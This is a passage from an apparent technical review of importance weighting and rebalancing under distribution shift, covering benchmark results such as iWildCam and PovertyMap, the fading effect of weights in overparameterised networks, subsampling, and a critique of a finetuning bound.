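| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.47 | – |
| ColoredMNIST, accuracy on hardest source | 10.0 | 12.0 | 37.0 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 33.7 | – |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 55.8 | 69.4 |
| Amazon reviews, accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 | 53.8 | – |
| Py150, accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 67.2 | – |

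iWildCam gives the clearest gain. The task is to identify animals in photographs from cameras that are absent from the training data. F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are right, and macro F1 averages this over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The score of 35.5 has a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs, against 1.3 for ordinary training. Giving rare species more weight cannot explain the gain by itself, since a baseline that only did that scored 26.2. Without labels or compression of the embeddings, rebalancing scored 31.5, hardly better than ordinary training. CORAL, a method that makes the network's internal features similar across cameras, scored 32.8. The published accuracy figures are no help here, because for every rebalanced model the accuracy on new cameras is identical to that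 on familiar ones, presumably through a copying error.

In PovertyMap, the task is to predict wealth from satellite images. With rebalancing, the worst-group correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.65 in countries that were in the training data, but only from 0.45 to 0.47 in unseen countries. The latter improvement is small compared with the variation between sets of countries (standard deviation 0.10 for the rebalanced model). Loukas and colleagues attribute the weaker result in unseen countries to inputs outside the training domain, because many images from those countries had a very low estimated density.

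ColoredMNIST is the coloured-digit task from an earlier section, where colour misleads the network in the test source. Weights based on inputs alone cannot solve this, even with perfect density estimates, because they change how common each input is but not how its label depends on it, and colour remains the better guide in the training data. Weights that use labels can give more weight to digits whose colour is unusual for their class, which weakens the link between colour and label. But the labels are noisy, so weights from a perfectly estimated density would remove the link between shape and label as well, leaving the network nothing to learn. The score of 37.0 (±10.7) therefore probably depends on an embedding that reflects colour more than shape, and it is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

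Loukas and colleagues report that the density fitted poorly on the last four data sets. On FMoW, where the test satellite images were taken in later years than the training images, the gain is about as large as the variation between runs. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the improvement comes from balancing the labels, since giving both classes equal weight already reaches 69.2%. There is no gain on Amazon reviews or on Py150, a code-completion task. The researchers conclude that rebalancing consistently helps when the density fits well and the covariate shift is large. To use this rule, one would need a way to recognise a good fit before seeing the test results, and two satisfactory fits with real images are weak evidence that the rule holds generally.

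### Weights lose their effect in networks that fit everything

As with Group DRO, once a large network fits every training example, weighting the examples can't reduce the training loss any further. The bound's other terms don't depend on how the learner found the model, so a network trained without weighting has the same guarantee if it also fits every example and is no steeper.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether importance weights change what deep networks learn. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the network predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on the share of images classified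 as dogs.

The differently weighted networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in the random seed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes of nine networks for each weighting, which removes some random variation. The effect of the weights also faded when the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, and when they finetuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. A later replication on the scale of a student project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), got consistent results.

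The usual loss functions explain much of this. Let the margin $m$ measure how firmly the model puts an example on the correct side. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to lowering the margin by 5.5. Once the network classifies every example correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up the network's outputs, so the margins grow without limit. A shift of 5.5 is large when margins are around 10, but it is about half a per cent of a margin of 1,000. For linear classifiers, the boundary ends up where it maximises the smallest margin, and this position depends only on where the examples are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses the effect formally, including for nonlinear networks.

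*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO and most other forms of DRO. For a linear model with squared loss, each training step changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change is always a combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, and the weights affect only the path to that solution. In a small demonstration with five images of a 0 and one of a 1, ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same coefficients.

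Zhai and colleagues prove that, for very wide neural networks trained for unlimited time, the difference between the predictions from weighted and unweighted training shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power $-1/4$. The theorem also assumes squared loss, small steps and a particular starting point. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found for Group DRO.

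Practical training often stops long before this limit. BERT's predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle under extreme weights, but people usually finetune it for three or four. Weights can therefore still matter in ordinary finetuning, but their effect depends on when training stops, and stopping time is an odd way to control how much a rare patient counts.

### Keeping the effect of the weights

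Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large coefficients, which keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, restored some of the effect of reweighting. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it, though they could not fully explain why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when reweighting still changes what a network learns.

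Another option is to train fewer coefficients. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose example weights when a learner retrains only the last layer of a network. When there are more examples than coefficients, the layer usually can't fit them all, so the weights affect how well it fits each one.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of importance weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss at a large margin $m$ is roughly $1/m^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which remains a large change however large the margins grow. They prove that the final boundary of a linear classifier then depends on the weights.

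They also analyse a problem where one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other in training but equally common in testing. The boundary learned with the usual loss has an error rate of at least 1/8. With the polynomial loss and weights near $\tau^3$, the error rate goes to zero as the sample grows. For a ten-to-one imbalance, the weight is about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. The proof requires many more input variables than examples, and two well-separated classes. In experiments on unbalanced photographs and on CelebA, neural networks trained with the polynomial loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the usual loss with weights.

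Both of these experiments correct for unbalanced classes or groups, not for an uneven density of inputs. The theory also requires training data wherever test inputs can occur. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) mentions another remedy, importance tempering, which also aims to improve the decision boundary of large networks.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) tests weighting towards uniform more directly. It studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its input without any change to its coefficients. The study weighted the pretraining tasks to be approximately uniform over the range of observed values. For linear regression, this improved results slightly when the test tasks differed greatly from the pretraining tasks. For tasks based on random processes, it helped somewhat when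 the pretraining tasks had a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t), and hardly at all when they had a generalised normal distribution.

### Removing examples instead of weighting them

Removing training examples can work when weighting them fails. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, which requires every weight to stay above zero in the limit. Removing an example sets its weight to zero, so the theorem does not cover it. The same explanation fits the good results that Idrissi and colleagues got from subsampling.

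Evening out the data this way discards some of them. The hospital would keep all 1,000 patients from the sparse nine tenths of the domain, but only 111 of the 9,000 from the crowded tenth. That leaves 1,111 of its 10,000 patients, slightly fewer than the weighted sample's effective size of 1,233.

Removing exact duplicates is different from removing distinct examples. If 100 copies of one record each get a weight of 1/100, they count as a single record, so inverse-density weighting and deduplication have the same effect. Wang and colleagues note that repeating an example is equivalent to giving it a larger weight, and that it leaves the maximum-margin boundary unchanged. So if a network is trained until it reaches that boundary, deduplication would reduce computing time without changing the predictions. It should affect predictions more when a model stops training early or can't fit all the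 data.

Clustering avoids estimating a density for each example. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a family of models that search collections of document pages, uses it to keep common subjects from dominating training. It converts each page image to 3,072 numbers, compresses these to 50, groups the pages into 14 clusters with the k-means algorithm, and samples equally from the clusters. If a cluster contains 1% of the pages, its pages appear about seven times as often as before. But a tight cluster of similar invoices gets the same share as a cluster of very different diagrams, so sampling evenly across clusters does not necessarily cover the domain evenly. The result also depends on how many clusters the developer chooses.

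Other methods remove examples that add little to the rest. *RL-Selector* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose a subset based on how redundant the examples are. Training a large image model, ViT-L, on the subset saved more than 48 hours of GPU time with no loss of performance. The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between clusters by the width of the widest cluster. It was 92% higher with 90% of one data set than with the full set.

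Savings on this scale suggest that many examples are unnecessary for average performance, but they are weaker evidence about performance on diverse test distributions. A higher Dunn index means that the selected examples form tighter, better separated clusters. Dropping unusual examples that lie between clusters is one way to raise the index, but inverse-density weighting would favour those examples.

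### Gentle finetuning

Finetuning continues the training of a pretrained model on data for a new task. If those data are uneven, it seems sensible not to let them change the model much. Loukas and colleagues offer a theorem in support of this. It concerns a learner that draws its model at random, from a distribution $\pi$ before seeing the training data and from $\pi_Z$ afterwards. Let $D = \sum_f |\pi_Z(f) - \pi(f)|$ measure how far finetuning has moved the distribution over models. Under zero-one loss,

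$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi_Z}\big[r_{\text{exp}}(f;q)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi_Z}\big[\hat r(f)\big] + 2D,$$

provided that $\pi$ is unbiased, meaning that for every input it gives each possible class the same probability.

The condition makes the guarantee useless, as a short calculation shows. With $K$ classes, an unbiased $\pi$ has an average error rate of $1 - 1/K$ on any data, which is the rate for guessing. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so moving from $\pi$ to $\pi_Z$ can lower the average by at most $D/2$. The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore at least

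$$1 - \frac{1}{K} - \frac{D}{2} + 2D \;=\; 1 - \frac{1}{K} + \frac{3D}{2}.$$

The bound never guarantees better performance than guessing, and it gets worse as the model learns more. With two classes, reducing the training error from 50% to 10% requires $D$ to be at least 0.8, which makes the bound at least 1.7. Loukas and colleagues do not mention this consequence.

The theorem looks suspect because its right-hand side does not contain $\gamma$. The same bound would therefore apply to the error under every distribution, including those concentrated around a single unseen input. The two-target argument rules out any such bound below 1/2 for two classes when the learner knows nothing about the target.

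A pretrained model is valuable because it is not unbiased in this sense. If it is already right about most inputs, a simpler argument applies. Suppose that before finetuning its error rate is at most 8% under every distribution in the family, and that finetuning moves the model by a distance $D = 0.02$. The error rate can increase by at most $D/2$, so afterwards it is at most 9% under every distribution. This guarantee is meaningful, but it requires the user to know the pretrained model's DD risk, and it covers only models drawn at random. For a single finetuned network and a continuous $\pi$, $D$ takes its largest value, 2, however little the coefficients have changed.

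The case for gentle finetuning therefore has to come from experiments. Loukas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues of language models finetuned on human preferences, in which performance on familiar and unfamiliar data was correlated only when the models were close to their starting point. In their own test, on ColoredMNIST, Loukas and colleagues selected the trained model whose coefficients had moved least, instead of selecting by validation error. With ordinary training, this raised accuracy on the hardest source from 10.0% to 11.0% but lowered it on the source with the strongest colour cue from 71.7% to 66.9%. With rebalancing that used labels, the same selection rule raised accuracy on the hardest source from 10.8% to 37.0%.

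That larger gain depends on the combination, because neither distance-based selection nor rebalancing with labels got above 12% alone. It also isn't evidence about finetuning, because the researchers used a pretrained network only to compute the weights. They trained the classifier itself from scratch, so they measured its distance from random starting coefficients. Staying close to the starting coefficients limits how much a network learns from its data, including the misleading colours. If those coefficients are pretrained, it also preserves what the model already knows. Loukas and colleagues dropped "gentle finetuning" from the title of their workshop version, though its abstract still mentions finetuning.
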